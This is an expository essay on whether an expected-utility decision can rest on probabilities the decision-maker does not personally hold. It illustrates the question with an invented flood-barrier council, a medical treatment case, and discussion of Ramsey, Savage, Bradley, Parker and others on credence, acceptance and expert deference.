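# Whether a decision may rest on probabilities the decision-maker does not hold

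## Probabilities, expected utility and one decision with three candidate numbers

People who must choose under uncertainty often defend the choice by citing a probability. A minister cites the chance of a drought, an insurer the chance of a hurricane, a prosecutor the chance that a stranger's DNA would match the sample. In many such cases the decider (the person or body that makes the choice and must answer for it) took the number from a specialist or a computer model and may have no settled opinion on the matter. It is disputed whether such a number can justify the choice.

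The dispute belongs to decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally among options. Hansson's *Decision Theory* (1994) explains that the subject takes ethical or political goals as given: if a general wants to win the war, the theorist tries to tell him how, and leaves aside whether he should. Much of decision theory concerns how to act when information is missing, and the usual tool for that is probability. On the standard account, the probabilities that count are the decider's own. A book chapter by the philosopher Michael Titelbaum, also titled *Decision Theory*, describes the recommended act as the one that best serves the agent's values, given how she sees the world.

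### Three things "probability" can mean

In mathematics a probability is a number between 0 and 1 that obeys a few rules, which Andrei Kolmogorov set out in 1933. The most important is additivity: if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. A fair die therefore lands on an even number with probability 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6, or 1/2. The rules yield new probabilities from old ones, but they do not fix the numbers one starts with, except for certainty and impossibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that one needs an account of what the numbers measure to get those starting values. It distinguishes three main concepts of probability.

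A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim. Someone who would think it fair to stake £7 to win £3 on rain tomorrow has a credence in rain of about 0.7.

Evidential support is the degree to which a body of evidence favours a claim, regardless of what anyone believes. Seismological data may make a major earthquake in California this decade probable in this sense even if no Californian has looked at the data.

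Physical probability belongs to systems in the world and does not depend on anyone's opinion. For example, a radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. One familiar account identifies physical probability with frequency. On this account, the figure means that about 4 in every 10,000 such atoms decay in a year.

An invented case shows how three kinds of probability can differ. A workshop makes two kinds of bent coin in equal numbers. One kind lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time, and the two look alike. For a coin on the table, the frequency of heads is either 0.8 or 0.2. The evidence supports heads to degree 0.5, because nothing favours one kind over the other. An onlooker with a hunch may have a credence of 0.7. All of these numbers obey Kolmogorov's rules. Some philosophers doubt that all three concepts make sense, and others take one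 as basic and derive the rest from it. For the purposes of a decision, though, one clear difference is that a frequency, unlike a credence, doesn't need a person to hold it.

### Expected utility

Utility measures how good an outcome is for the decision-maker, which may differ from the outcome's value in money. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

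Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony (2018), in *Decision Theory Made Relevant*, work through the choice of a homeowner who can insure against a hurricane with a 1% probability. If she insures, she pays the premium for nothing in 99 cases out of 100. If she does not, she goes uncompensated in the remaining case. She should therefore insure if the utility she loses by paying the premium is less than 0.01/0.99, or about 1%, of the utility she would lose by going uncompensated. If the uncompensated loss is 300,000 units, she should accept a premium that lowers her utility by up to about 3,030 units. If the probability were 2%, that limit would be about 6,120. The recommendation depends on the probability as much as on the size of the loss, so it matters where the probability comes from.

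Decision-makers can often use statistics to estimate the probability of a hurricane or a fire. Gilboa and colleagues observe that there are too few similar and independent cases to do this for a financial crisis or a war. Under the classical theory, decision-makers should then use subjective probabilities, or credences, but the theory includes no method for finding them, and many managers feel that their beliefs are too vague to put into numbers. When several people must decide together, they can end up arguing endlessly over a figure.

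The orthodox reply is that the decision-maker should settle on a number anyway. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science* quotes the philosopher John Broome, who advises people without firm figures to "do your best with probabilities and values." The article contrasts this with the economist Martin Weitzman's point that giving catastrophic climate change a non-negligible probability radically alters how the options for cutting emissions compare. On the orthodox view, then, a very large decision may depend on a number that the decision-maker had to force herself to produce. She may therefore be tempted to take the number from someone, or something, better informed.

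### The council's decision

In an invented example, the council of a river town can raise its flood barriers now for £1m. If a flood comes during the life of the barriers, the town will lose £20m unless the council has raised them.

Raising the barriers costs £1m whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing if the river stays low and £20m if it floods, so its expected cost is the probability of a flood multiplied by £20m. The two expected costs are equal when that probability is 5%, so the council does better in expectation by raising the barriers if the probability is higher and by waiting if it is lower.

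Three numbers are available. The councillor who has to decide has a credence of 2% in a flood, and the hydrologist who advises her has a credence of 10%. Engineers have run a flood model 100 times with different settings for rainfall, soil and tides, and 8 of those runs show a flood.

| Source of the number | Probability of a flood | Expected loss from waiting | Cost of barriers | Better option |
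|---|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor's credence | 2% | £0.4m | £1m | Wait |
| Hydrologist's credence | 10% | £2m | £1m | Raise the barriers |
| Share of model runs | 8% | £1.6m | £1m | Raise the barriers |

The example simplifies by treating utility as proportional to money. If a £20m loss would bankrupt the council, and so be 40 times as bad as spending £1m rather than 20 times, the threshold falls to 2.5%. The example also gives the council no middle course. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a town that builds a low sea wall first and raises it later if it has to, which is clearly the best plan if the delay costs nothing. Finally, "flood" has to mean that the river rises above a certain level, not that water enters the town, because the barriers can affect only the second. Gilboa and colleagues insist that the states to which a decider assigns probabilities be ones that her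 own choice does not control.

The choice among the three numbers matters only because the threshold falls between them. If the loss at stake had been £60m, the threshold would have been about 1.7%, and even the councillor's own credence would have favoured the barriers. If it had been £8m, the threshold would have been 12.5%, and all three numbers would have favoured waiting. In such cases, a decider does not need to settle whose probability to use. With the barriers at £1m, the councillor's number and the model's lead to different decisions for any loss between £12.5m and £50m.

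Real cases pose the same problem with more candidate numbers. Roussos (2020), in *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty*, repeatedly uses the example of a policymaker who must plan the Thames flood defences for the next fifty years. The policymaker asks ten experts how likely the river is to rise by more than 50cm. Their answers range from unlikely to very likely, and he does not know enough to judge between them. Insurers who cover hurricane damage in the United States face a similar spread among models. According to *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, by Roussos, Richard Bradley and Roman Frigg, one leading modelling firm combines 13 hurricane models into its preferred forecast, and an assessment for a Florida state commission used 972.

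### What kind of number the 8% is

The 2% and the 10% are both credences, held by two people who know different amounts about rivers. The 8% is instead the share of model runs that end in a flood. We assume each run is deterministic, so its settings determine whether it ends in a flood. The share therefore depends on which settings the engineers chose to try. If they discard 40 runs that assumed dry winters, none of which produced a flood, the share rises from 8 in 100 to 8 in 60, or about 13%, even though nothing about the river has changed.

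The essay *What's this probability you're reporting?* makes this point about numbers from any collection of models. If nine out of ten models predict an event, calling that a 90% probability means giving the models equal weight, and someone has to choose both the models and the weights. If that choice expresses a person's considered view, the result is her credence; otherwise, the essay argues, it is hard to say what the result is. The essay allows that such numbers may still serve well as rules of thumb for people with limited time and information, provided those people give some reason for using them.

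Climate scientists already distinguish the share of model runs that produce an event from the probability of that event. *Expert Judgment for Climate Change Adaptation* (Thompson, Frigg and Helgeson, 2016) describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projected warming by 2100 under a scenario of unabated emissions. The panel fitted a bell curve to the results of many models, and the middle 90% of the curve ran from 2.6°C to 4.8°C. The panel's term for a 90% probability is "very likely", but it called this range only "likely", which means at least 66%. It reasoned that the models share faults, because they are all limited by computing power, use the same few simplified formulas, and are tuned to the climate of the twentieth century. The panel chose the lower figure by judging the models, not by running them again. A hydrologist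 who looked at the council's 100 runs might likewise settle on a probability of 10%, or of 4%.

### Calibration and Bayes' rule

How far the councillor should rely on the hydrologist's 10% depends partly on the hydrologist's record. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives probability *p* happen in a share *p* of cases. Suppose the hydrologist has said "10%" on 200 occasions. If a flood followed on 20 of them, she is calibrated at that level. If a flood followed on only 8, the share is 4%, and a councillor who corrected for that record would wait.

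Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, explains why a forecaster's calibration matters. If she is known to be calibrated, her forecasts indicate how often the event will occur, and anyone who thinks belief should follow known chances has reason to match them. But a forecaster who gives the long-run average every day can be perfectly calibrated and still not help anyone tell a dangerous winter from a safe one. Checking calibration also requires repeated forecasts. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Probabilities aren’t so scary* contrasts weather forecasts, which forecasters can check and adjust over many cycles, with climate probabilities, which express degrees of belief and cannot be checked this way.

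The councillor may have no useful record to consult. She can still treat the hydrologist's report as a piece of evidence and revise her credence by Bayes' rule. In its odds form the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of a flood divided by the probability of no flood before the report arrives, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, on which the probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B. When the expression for "flood, given the report" is divided by the one for "no flood, given the report", the probability of the report cancels.

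The councillor's 2% is equivalent to odds of 1 to 49. Suppose she thinks the hydrologist would give a figure this high with probability 60% if a flood were coming and 12% if not. The likelihood ratio is 60/12, or 5. Her new odds are 5 to 49, a probability of about 9.3%, so she should now raise the barriers. If she had thought the report only twice as probable with a flood coming as without one, she would have reached about 3.9% and should still wait. The likelihood ratio has to exceed 49/19, or about 2.6, for her probability to rise above 5%.

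In both calculations, the councillor forms a new credence that depends on where she started and on how reliable she takes the hydrologist to be. Neither result is the hydrologist's 10%. Roussos contrasts this with deference, in which the decision-maker adopts the expert's 10% as her own credence.

### The claim under examination

The claim is that a probability can justify a choice only if the decision-maker holds it or gets it from an expert they trust.

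In the council's case, the claim allows the 2%, because the councillor holds it, and the 10% if she trusts the hydrologist. It rules out the 8% as it stands, because no one has judged that a flood has that probability. On this view, a councillor who votes for the barriers and cites only the model runs lacks a justification that a colleague who cited the hydrologist would have. This seems odd at first, because she voted exactly as the hydrologist would have advised.

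The words "only if" make this a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. A councillor who arrived at 2% because of a pleasant dream holds that credence just as much as one who studied the river, but the claim doesn't imply that the dreamer's credence is a good basis for policy. *Whose Probabilities?* (online 2022), a paper by the philosopher Wendy Parker on predictions from groups of climate models, accordingly lists ownership as one requirement alongside justification and robustness.

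Disputes about the claim tend to run together three questions: which number to use, who must believe it, and who answers for the result.

Which number to use is a question about the calculation, and the choice is not limited to the three in the table. The councillor could average her own credence with the hydrologist's and get 6%, which favours the barriers even though neither of them holds that credence.

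It is harder to say whether the decider, the expert, somebody at some stage, or nobody must believe the number. People can accept a claim, using it as a premise in deciding, without believing it. Roussos's thesis cites an analysis of scientific consensus along these lines, in which most members of a group use a claim in their reasoning and endorse it as the group's position, although they may not personally hold it. Deciders also depart from the numbers they receive. Some insurers told Roussos, Bradley and Frigg that they multiply the models' average probability by a factor greater than one because they are dissatisfied with the average, though they have no principled way to choose the factor.

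Responsibility for the result depends on roles and rules as much as on belief. The hydrologist may have to defend her forecast to other hydrologists, but the councillor has to defend the spending, or the flood, to the town. Suppose the council had adopted a standing rule to raise the barriers whenever more than 5% of model runs showed a flood. The decision would then use the 8% figure. Perhaps nobody would believe that number, but the council would still have to answer for adopting the rule.

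## Why a probability might need an owner to justify a choice

The councillor multiplies £20m by a probability to find out which option is better, given how likely a flood is. If she has no reason to think a flood that likely, it is unclear why the result should guide her. This is the basic case for requiring a probability to have an owner. As an argument it has three premises:

1. Expected utility justifies a choice to a decider only through probabilities that express how likely she may take the outcomes to be.
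2. A number has that standing only if it is her own judgement, or the judgement of someone she has reason to accept in place of her own.
3. A number that nobody stands behind is neither of these.

It follows that a probability nobody holds cannot justify a choice through an expected-utility calculation. The choice might still be justified in another way. For example, if raising the barriers cost nothing, the council should raise them whatever the probability of a flood. But the argument is valid, so anyone who wants to defend such a calculation must reject one of the argument's premises.

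### What is best in fact and what is best on the decider's probabilities

Premise 1 ties justification to the decision-maker's point of view, which may be mistaken. Bradley (2015) raises this objection in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, using the example of a person who mistakes vinegar for wine. Drinking the vinegar maximises expected utility given her beliefs, but by her own standards she would do better not to drink it. So perhaps a justified choice is the one with the best result.

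A well-known medical case from Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991) counts against this. In Fred Feldman's version, Dr Jill has three treatments for her patient John. Treatment B is sure to cure him but has uncomfortable side effects. One of A and C would cure him without side effects and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Suppose, for illustration, that a cure without side effects has a utility of 100, a cure with side effects 80, and death −1,000.

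| Treatment | Utility if A is the perfect cure | Utility if C is the perfect cure | Expected utility at 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −1,000 | −450 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |

Jill should prescribe B even if A happens to be the perfect cure, and even though she knows that either A or C would be better than B. She would also go wrong by choosing the treatment most likely to be best, because A and C each have a 50% chance of being best and B has none.

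Physical probabilities do not help Jill either, because the effects of the drugs are already fixed, like the bias of the bent coin. Only probabilities that reflect the information she has favour B.

Bradley defends the decision-maker's point of view with the principle that "ought" implies "can". A person cannot base a choice on probabilities she has no way of knowing, so when she decides, the most she can do is act consistently on the judgements she has reached. Other people may still think that she should have done more to improve those judgements. In one sense, someone who bought a losing lottery ticket "should" have bought the winning one, but she could not have followed that advice when she was choosing a ticket.

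### A number she does not believe and a hunch she does

Suppose a hospital computer program now prints a probability of 99% that A is the perfect cure. The expected utility of A is then 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000, or 89, which beats B's 80. Jill doesn't believe the printout. She thinks the program has no information she lacks, and her credence stays at 50%. If she prescribes A and cites the 99%, she gives John a drug she considers as likely to kill him as to cure him. The printout does not seem to justify this. The reason, according to premise 2, is that the 99% is neither her judgement nor that of anyone she has reason to follow.

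Bradley's more general account supports the premise. When an observer models someone else's decision, the probabilities describe that person's state of mind. When a decision-maker assigns probabilities for her own use, she is making up her mind about the world. The councillor who writes down 2% is judging how likely the river is to flood, and she wants that judgement to be accurate. If she copies a number into the calculation without making that judgement, she has not yet settled how likely she thinks a flood is.

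However, holding a probability is not enough to justify a choice, as in the case of the councillor who relied on a dream. Suppose Jill has a credence of 99% that A is the perfect cure because she likes the colour of the bottle. If she prescribes A because her own probability now gives it an expected utility of 89, hardly anyone would call the prescription justified.

In Bradley's terms, Jill's fault is that her judgement responds badly to the world, as happens when people overlook evidence or form beliefs by an unreliable process. He would not call her irrational, because he reserves that word for inconsistency and she is consistent. Premise 1 therefore has to concern how likely she *may* take the outcomes to be, which can differ from how likely she does take them to be. Parker's separate requirement of justification addresses the same gap.

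Critics of the argument can use this concession. If the hunch cannot justify a choice because it lacks evidence or a reliable source, perhaps a probability needs only evidence or a reliable source, and no owner.

### Two rivals: the evidence and the track record

The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that evidential probability is a logical relation between premises and a conclusion, like entailment but weaker. The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends a related view in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). He holds that a person's evidence is everything she knows, and that the evidential probability of a claim is its probability conditional on that knowledge. The calculation starts from a distribution that measures roughly how plausible claims are before any investigation. Williamson does not identify this distribution with anyone's credences.

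On the evidential view, premise 2 is false. Jill's evidence supports the claim that A is the perfect cure to degree 50%, whatever she feels about the bottle. That probability justifies prescribing B even if no one in the hospital has a credence of 50% in the claim. The view therefore easily handles the hunch, which is a difficult case for anyone who thinks a probability justifies a choice solely because the decision-maker holds it.

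Defenders of ownership can reply that someone may make the choice the evidence supports without making it for a good reason. If Jill reaches for A on her hunch and picks up B by mistake, she gives John the right treatment but can hardly claim to have decided well. They can add that evidence has owners too. A report in a locked archive may show which drug is which, but it has no bearing on what Jill should do tonight. On Williamson's account the relevant evidence is what she knows, so the probability need not be anyone's degree of belief, but it still depends on her knowledge.

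The evidential view does not automatically support the council's 8% either. The model runs are only part of the councillor's evidence, and all of it together might support a flood to a different degree, or to no exact degree. Keynes thought many probabilities have no numerical value. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, objected that he could not perceive the logical relations Keynes described, and that people seem unable to agree on them even in simple cases. If somebody has to estimate how far the evidence supports a flood, the council again depends on a person's judgement.

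The other rival view applies reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, to decisions. On this view, a procedure's good record is enough to justify the choices that follow from it. Suppose 100 towns face the same choice as the council, the flood model gives each a probability of 8%, and 8 of them flood. If all the towns wait, they lose £160m in total. If they all raise their barriers, they spend £100m. A national agency that makes every town follow the model therefore saves £60m compared with waiting, even if every councillor in the country privately believes the probability is 2%.

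This argument is strong where a record exists, but somebody has to judge whether the town on this river resembles the towns in the record. A councillor who knows the record and judges that it does will normally move her own credence towards 8%, so premise 2 is satisfied after all.

The two views give different answers when nobody knows about the record. A council might plan its flood defences from an old almanac whose figures are accurate, though nobody knows it. A strict reliabilist has to count the council's choices as justified, whereas most people would probably say that the council was lucky. A regulator comparing procedures by their results over many towns might accept the reliabilist's verdict. But a resident who asks why the council spent the money wants a reason that the council had at the time, and the almanac's accuracy cannot be that reason because the council did not know about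 it.

### Whether using a number already makes it one's own

Premise 3 is true only if a decision-maker can use a probability that nobody holds. The founding theories of modern expected utility give a reason to doubt this.

In "Truth and Probability" (1926), Ramsey proposed measuring beliefs through choices. Suppose a farmer is indifferent between getting 30 units of utility for certain and taking a gamble that yields 100 if it rains and 0 if it does not. Her degree of belief in rain is then 30/100, or 0.3. Ramsey also derived the scale of utility from choices, starting from a claim that the person believes to degree one half and does not care about for its own sake. He sketched a proof that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, her degrees of belief obey the rules of probability.

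The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti instead defined a person's probability by the bets she considers fair. In *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) define a bet as fair for someone if she would take either side of it, and her degree of belief as the fair price divided by the prize. If she regards £3 as the fair price of a bet that pays £10 if it rains, her degree of belief in rain is 0.3. De Finetti proved that anyone whose prices break the rules of probability can be offered bets that together guarantee her a loss. For example, someone who pays 60p for a bet that pays £1 if it rains, and another 60p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't, will spend £1.20 and get £1 back.

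The statistician Leonard Savage went further in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He began with a person's preferences among acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. His axioms require, among other things, that she can rank any two acts and that her ranking is transitive, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. They also require her to ignore states in which the acts she is comparing have the same consequence. Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy all the axioms, there is exactly one probability distribution that, together with a utility scale, makes the act she prefers always the one with the higher expected utility. The utility scale is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Theorists call such a result a representation theorem because it shows how numbers can represent preferences.

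Savage took preferring one act to another to mean that the person would choose the first if only those two were available. This suggests a behaviourist objection to the argument for ownership. If a person's credences are just the probabilities that fit her choices, then a councillor who always chooses as though a flood had a probability of 8% has a credence of 8%. Owning a number would only mean using it consistently, so premise 3 would not apply to any number used that way.

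The objection threatens the distinction between owning and using a probability only if the councillor uses the number in every part of her life. Suppose she votes for the barriers on the basis of the 8%, but insures her own riverside house as though the probability were 2%. Her choices as a whole do not fit 8%, so even a behaviourist can say that she accepts the number for official purposes without holding it.

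Those who regard credence as a mental state reply that even then it can differ from the probability that fits the choices. Bradley points out that a critic can accept a representation theorem and still deny that its probabilities measure the person's beliefs, since they may measure something else that shapes her preferences. Suppose the councillor's credence in a flood is 2%, but she thinks a pound matters four times as much in a flooded town as in a dry one. Her fair price for a ticket that pays £1 in a flood is then about 7.5p, because 0.02 × 4 × 92.5 roughly equals 0.98 × 7.5. Savage's method assumes that a consequence has the same utility in every state, so it would assign her a credence of about 7.5%. She would choose almost exactly like someone who believed the flood model, even though she doesn't believe it.

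Bets can also distort the beliefs they are supposed to measure. In *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, Eriksson and Rabinowicz argue that a person's degree of belief in a claim can differ from her degree of belief that the claim would be true if she bet on it. A smoker might doubt that he will give up this year but expect to succeed if he had bet £1,000 on it.

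Eriksson and Hájek, in *What are Degrees of Belief?*, reject several leading attempts to define degree of belief by bets or preferences, including Ramsey's and de Finetti's. One of their examples is a Zen monk who has no preferences but still finds some things more likely than others. They conclude that degree of belief should be a basic concept, not defined in other terms. Some philosophers still defend accounts based on preference. Ramsey himself later gave up the psychological reading of subjective probability. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

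Treating credence as a mental state creates a problem when the decision-maker is an institution. Bradley notes that if preference is defined by choice, anything with a pattern of choices can have preferences, including groups and machines. A council has such a pattern but no obvious state of mind. He favours a mixed account, on which a preference is a judgement that one option is better, together with a disposition to choose it. On that account, a councillor who follows the model only because a rule requires it has the disposition without the judgement. A council might supply the judgement by going beyond the rule and formally resolving that a flood has a probability of 8%, then undertaking to defend that figure.

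### Choices a decider can defend to others

The argument for ownership concerns what justifies a choice to the decision-maker, but a council also has to justify its choices to the town. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) separate these two aims in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*. They call a choice objectively rational if the decision-maker can convince others that she is right to make it, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that she is wrong. They use "objective" to mean agreement between people, without claiming that the choice matches an independent truth.

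Their model gives the decider a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Preferring one option to another is objectively rational if the preferred option's expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set. Suppose the evidence leaves the council with a range from 2% to 10%. The expected loss from waiting then lies between £0.4m and £2m, and the barriers cost £1m. Neither option does at least as well as the other across the whole range, so the councillor cannot prove her case for either.

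If better evidence narrowed the range to between 6% and 10%, the expected loss from waiting would be between £1.2m and £2m, and the barriers would be the better choice at every probability in the range. The councillor could then defend them to anyone who accepted the range. Neither she nor anyone else would need to hold a particular probability within it. This is a reason to doubt that each probability in a justification must have its own owner.

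When the range leaves the choice open, the council still has to do something. Gilboa and colleagues connect the two kinds of rationality with two conditions:

- *Consistency:* any preference that the decider can justify to others must also be one on which she acts.
- *Caution:* she prefers an option with a certain result unless she can show that the uncertain alternative is at least as good.

Together with some more technical conditions, these imply that the decider should compare options by their lowest expected utility under any probability in the set. By this rule, the council should raise the barriers, because the expected loss at 10%, the top of the range from 2% to 10%, is £2m, and raising them costs £1m. The paper acknowledges that critics often find this reliance on the worst case unreasonable. If the decider drops *Caution*, she may use a smaller set of probabilities or a single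 one from the original set, such as the councillor's own 2%.

The model also shows what is wrong with Jill's hunch. If she has no information about which drug is which, the set contains every probability from 0 to 1, including her 99%. Without *Caution*, she can prescribe A and nobody can show that she is inconsistent. But she has no argument that would persuade John's family, who can point out that 1% is also in the set. If she accepts *Caution*, she must prescribe B, because its result is certain and she cannot show that A is at least as good.

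Owning a probability therefore protects a decision-maker from the charge of inconsistency more than it persuades anyone else. Townspeople who trust the flood model but distrust the councillor will not care that she sincerely believes the 2% figure. Gilboa and colleagues admit, however, that what counts as hard evidence is ultimately subjective, much like a statistician's choice of significance threshold. So even if no one holds any single probability in a range, someone still has to defend the range's endpoints.

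### Whether a trusted expert is a second source

Premise 2 allows a decider to rely on her own judgement or on that of someone she has reason to accept in place of her own. In either case, the probability she uses in the calculation is her own credence. If the councillor adopts the hydrologist's 10%, it becomes her credence too, even though the number came from the hydrologist.

Bradley's account of advice fits this reading. He takes "you should do this" to mean roughly "if I were making the decision, I would do this". He argues that if the listener believes the speaker is better informed, consistency requires her to heed the recommendation. The requirement comes from the listener's own beliefs, although explaining exactly when such trust is rational requires a further theory. On this reading, requiring a probability to belong to the decider or to an expert she trusts amounts to requiring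 that she hold it herself.

The expert is a separate source if the decider uses the number without coming to believe it. The councillor may be unable to give up her own estimate of 2%, but her post obliges her to plan on the official forecast of 10%, and she thinks this is a sensible division of labour. She accepts the 10% as a premise for the vote, while the hydrologist believes it. Premise 2 permits this, because it requires only that she have reason to accept the hydrologist's judgement in place of her own. Anyone who insists that the decider herself hold the probability needs a stronger premise and would have to condemn much ordinary official practice.

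In both versions the councillor judges that the hydrologist deserves to be followed. This makes premise 3 less decisive than it seems. If her judgement about the hydrologist lets her use the 10% in her decision, a judgement about the flood model might let her use the 8% in the same way. The 8% would have had no owner when the computer produced it, but she would become its owner by adopting it. A defender of the argument can answer that the 10% was already somebody's judgement about the river, whereas the 8% was only a count of model runs. The councillor would then have to turn the count into a judgement herself or find someone competent to do so.

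## Owning a probability and using a model's output

A councillor who writes "8%" in a committee paper may be using the number in several ways, some of which involve no judgement about the river.

### Reporting, accepting, adopting and owning

She may just be reporting the number. If she writes that 8 of the engineers' 100 runs ended in a flood, she commits herself only to having copied the figure correctly.

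The councillor may instead accept the 8%, using it as a premise in her decision. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), L. Jonathan Cohen treated belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of reasoning from it. A defence lawyer may accept throughout a trial that her client is innocent without feeling that he is. Cohen argued that people can choose what to accept but not what to believe, and that accepting claims commits them to whatever follows from those claims. A councillor who accepts the 8%, the costs and the rule of maximising expected utility therefore has to support the barriers, even if the river feels safe to her.

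Michael Bratman, in *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context*, stressed that what a person accepts can reasonably vary with her purpose, but her beliefs should not. Someone planning a building project may collect a range of estimates and assume the cost will be at the top of the range, because running out of money halfway would be so bad. She would not assume this if a friend offered her a bet on the final cost.

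When the councillor adopts a number, her own credence changes to match it because she trusts the source. She cannot do this at will. If the engineers' report leaves her as doubtful as before, a council resolution will not make her 8% confident of a flood.

A decision-maker owns a probability if she holds it as a judgement about the world and will answer for it. She may have worked it out herself, or adopted it from someone else if she can say why she trusted that person. A councillor who privately agrees with the hydrologist's 10%, but tells the town that the number was the hydrologist's and none of her business, has adopted the figure without owning it.

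One way to find out how someone is using a probability is to ask whether she would bet on it. In *Uncertainty in climate science and climate policy*, the statistician Jonathan Rougier and the climate scientist Michel Crucifix (2012) recommend this question to anyone who receives a probability from a scientist. If he gives an event a probability *p*, would he stake £*p* to receive £1 if it happens? An engineer who reports an 8% chance of a flood but would gladly pay £0.12 for a ticket that pays £1 if it occurs has a higher credence than she reports. Rougier and Crucifix regard such bets as a useful fallback, not as the measure of every probability. That seems right, because a bet can easily misrepresent a belief.

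Believing a probability and using it can also differ in what would make the decision-maker change the number. If she believes that a flood has a probability of 8%, she will raise that figure as soon as she learns that engineers upstream have removed a dam. She may keep 8% in the calculation, however, if she uses it because county planning rules prescribe it and the county has not revised them. She may have a good reason to do so, since neighbouring towns are planning on the same figure.

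The final question is whether she would answer for the probability. A flood does not show that a forecast of 10% was wrong, so the forecaster has to defend her reasoning and, over many forecasts, her calibration. Bratman's builder can answer for her decision to plan on the highest estimate, though she doesn't think the cost will be that high. A person who merely accepts a number can therefore be fully accountable for using it, but she cannot present it as her view of how likely the outcome is.

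### Ownership, justification and robustness

Climate scientists disagree about whether to turn the results of an ensemble (a set of runs from several models, or from one model with varied settings) into probabilities. In *Whose Probabilities?*, Wendy Parker defends a middle position and sets out the requirements of ownership, justification and robustness.

In a later paper, *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, Parker observes that experts sometimes offer estimates that they are not willing to "fully own". If asked, they would agree that the figures misdescribe how far current understanding constrains their expectations. One of her examples is the UK Climate Projections of 2009. The scientists who produced these probabilities advised users to rely on each distribution between the 10% and 90% levels, but not on the tails. In the same document, they acknowledged that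 the analysis left out some significant sources of uncertainty. If so, the middle of the distribution did not accurately represent their uncertainty either.

Parker thinks such cases arise partly because methods that yield exact probabilities are familiar and ready to use. Methods for making coarser estimates from expert judgement are less developed, and scientists may think they lack rigour.

Parker and Risbey, in *False Precision, Surprise and Improved Uncertainty Assessment*, call a similar requirement "faithfulness". A faithful report describes how much uncertainty its author believes there is. To show why this matters, they imagine a policymaker who will act only if the probability of some event exceeds 0.65. An expert reports 0.70, and she acts. But the expert believed only that the probability lay between 0.6 and 0.8, and if he had reported that range, she might not have acted.

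A faithful report can still be unjustified, like the doctor's 99% based on the look of a bottle. Parker and Risbey therefore also ask assessors to consider all the significant sources of uncertainty and all the relevant available evidence. In the check they describe, a scientist who wants to give a full probability curve for, say, future rainfall should first defend the curve's 5% and 95% points and its shape. If she can't, she should consider a less precise statement. She should also imagine that the true value turned out to be 10% above the top of her range. If she can easily explain how that might happen, her range is too narrow.

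An estimate is robust, in the usual sense, if it would stay much the same had the modellers made other reasonable choices. The council's 8% is not very robust, since discarding the 40 runs with dry winters raises it to about 13%. Parker argues that coarser estimates are more robust, because a modest change in an ensemble's results alters every exact probability calculated from them but often leaves a broad category unchanged. On the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "unlikely" covers probabilities from 0 to 33%, so a flood is unlikely at either 8% or 13%.

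But that description doesn't help the councillor, because her 5% threshold falls inside the category. A more robust estimate is less likely to settle a decision that depends on a few percentage points. Someone still has to judge whether the evidence supports a more precise estimate.

### What a risk manager needs from an expert

Rougier and Crucifix consider ownership from the point of view of the person who has to choose, whom they call the risk manager. She acts for a group of stakeholders, who pay for what she chooses and appoint an auditor to examine how she chose it. In the flood example, the councillor is the risk manager and the townspeople are the stakeholders.

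Suppose a decision-maker wants to know how high the water in the Thames Estuary will be in 2100. On her own, she might say only that it will probably be between today's level and two metres above it. She can consult an expert, whom Rougier and Crucifix define as a person whose judgements she accepts as her own. She then adopts the expert's probabilities in place of hers. She must be able to justify to the auditor her choice of expert and how she obtained the expert's judgement.

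They make three demands of a scientist who wants this role. He should answer the question, own the judgement and be coherent.

The first demand excludes conditions that the risk manager did not ask for. If she wants to know how likely a flood is, "8%, assuming that the model is correct" does not answer her question. A scientist who cannot assess the limitations of his own simulator can hardly expect her to assess them. Rougier and Crucifix admit that a scientist who honestly accounts for everything he doesn't know may give a range so wide that it hides any difference between the options, and that the risk manager may then choose a rival who sounds more certain.

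Coherence requires the scientist's probabilities to obey the rules of probability. For example, he can't give a flood before 2060 a lower probability than a flood before 2050. Rougier and Crucifix add that a flawless calculation should not impress anyone too much, because a problem usually has to be simplified before anyone can do the calculation.

A scientist owns a judgement only if he gives his own view. If he answers "according to the recent IPCC report", he risks nothing, and they think the risk manager should treat his answer as worthless. They value the panel's reports as sources of information but claim that "no one owns the judgements in them". A sensible risk manager would consult a climate scientist who had read the reports and understood how the panel works.

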